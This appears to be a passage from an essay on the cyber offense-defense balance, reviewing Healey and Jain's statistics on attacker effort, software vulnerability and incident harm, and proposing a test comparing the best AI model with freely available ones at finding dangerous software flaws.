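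The word "cult" is too strong. Buterin himself also proposed liability rules and a way to cut off computing power because he doubted that defenses would arrive in time, and most public warnings about AI are about attack. But the objection is a useful caution for anyone who treats the failures of 1914 and the 1930s as proof that defenders usually win.

### What people can measure now

Measuring current trends is more promising than making one sweeping prediction. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, wrote that attackers had held the advantage across the internet for decades. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, proposed a way to tell whether this was changing. They grouped the available statistics into measures of how hard attackers have to work, how vulnerable software is, and how much harm attacks do.

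The first two groups had improved. In 2011, intruders typically spent more than 400 days inside a network before anyone noticed and removed them; in recent data, they spent about 12. The share of tested applications without any of the most critical kinds of web security flaw rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2025. The median time companies took to fix serious flaws found in security tests fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37.

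Harm had mostly grown. Companies reported about 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and the median loss from an incident was about 15 times higher. The biggest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses had become twice as likely. But criminals' total income from ransomware fell by 35 percent in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay.

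These results can all be true at once. If better security halves the chance that hackers break into any one system, but a company now has eight times as many systems online, it will suffer four times as many break-ins. Defense has improved relative to attack on each system, but the company is worse off because it has more systems to protect.

Some indicators are also hard to interpret. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain counted this as a good sign, since faster repairs may be forcing attackers to hurry. But better attack tools would also shorten the time, and that explanation is more plausible now, given the 2026 evidence of AI quickly turning published fixes into attacks.

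Most of the data come from security companies, which use different methods and see mainly their own customers. Healey and Jain accept this and look for trends that several sources share. Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025) praised the approach and repeated their warning that tougher defenses could leave "fewer but fiercer predators." If only the most capable attackers remain, average security could improve while the ability to break into well-protected networks becomes concentrated among a few attackers.

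The indicators would not show that concentration. They count only attacks that somebody noticed, so they would miss the best methods if a state were saving them for a war. They also compare attackers in general with defenders in general, but the concentration of power depends on how the leader compares with everyone else.

A more direct test would be to have the best model and the best freely available one examine the same software, then count the dangerous flaws that only the best model finds. If that number fell from 30 to 3 over several years, freely available models would be catching up at finding the flaws that matter for defense. If it rose from 30 to 300, power would be shifting toward those with the best models, even if the average company were getting safer. The test would not measure what unreleased models can do, and its results would apply only to software.
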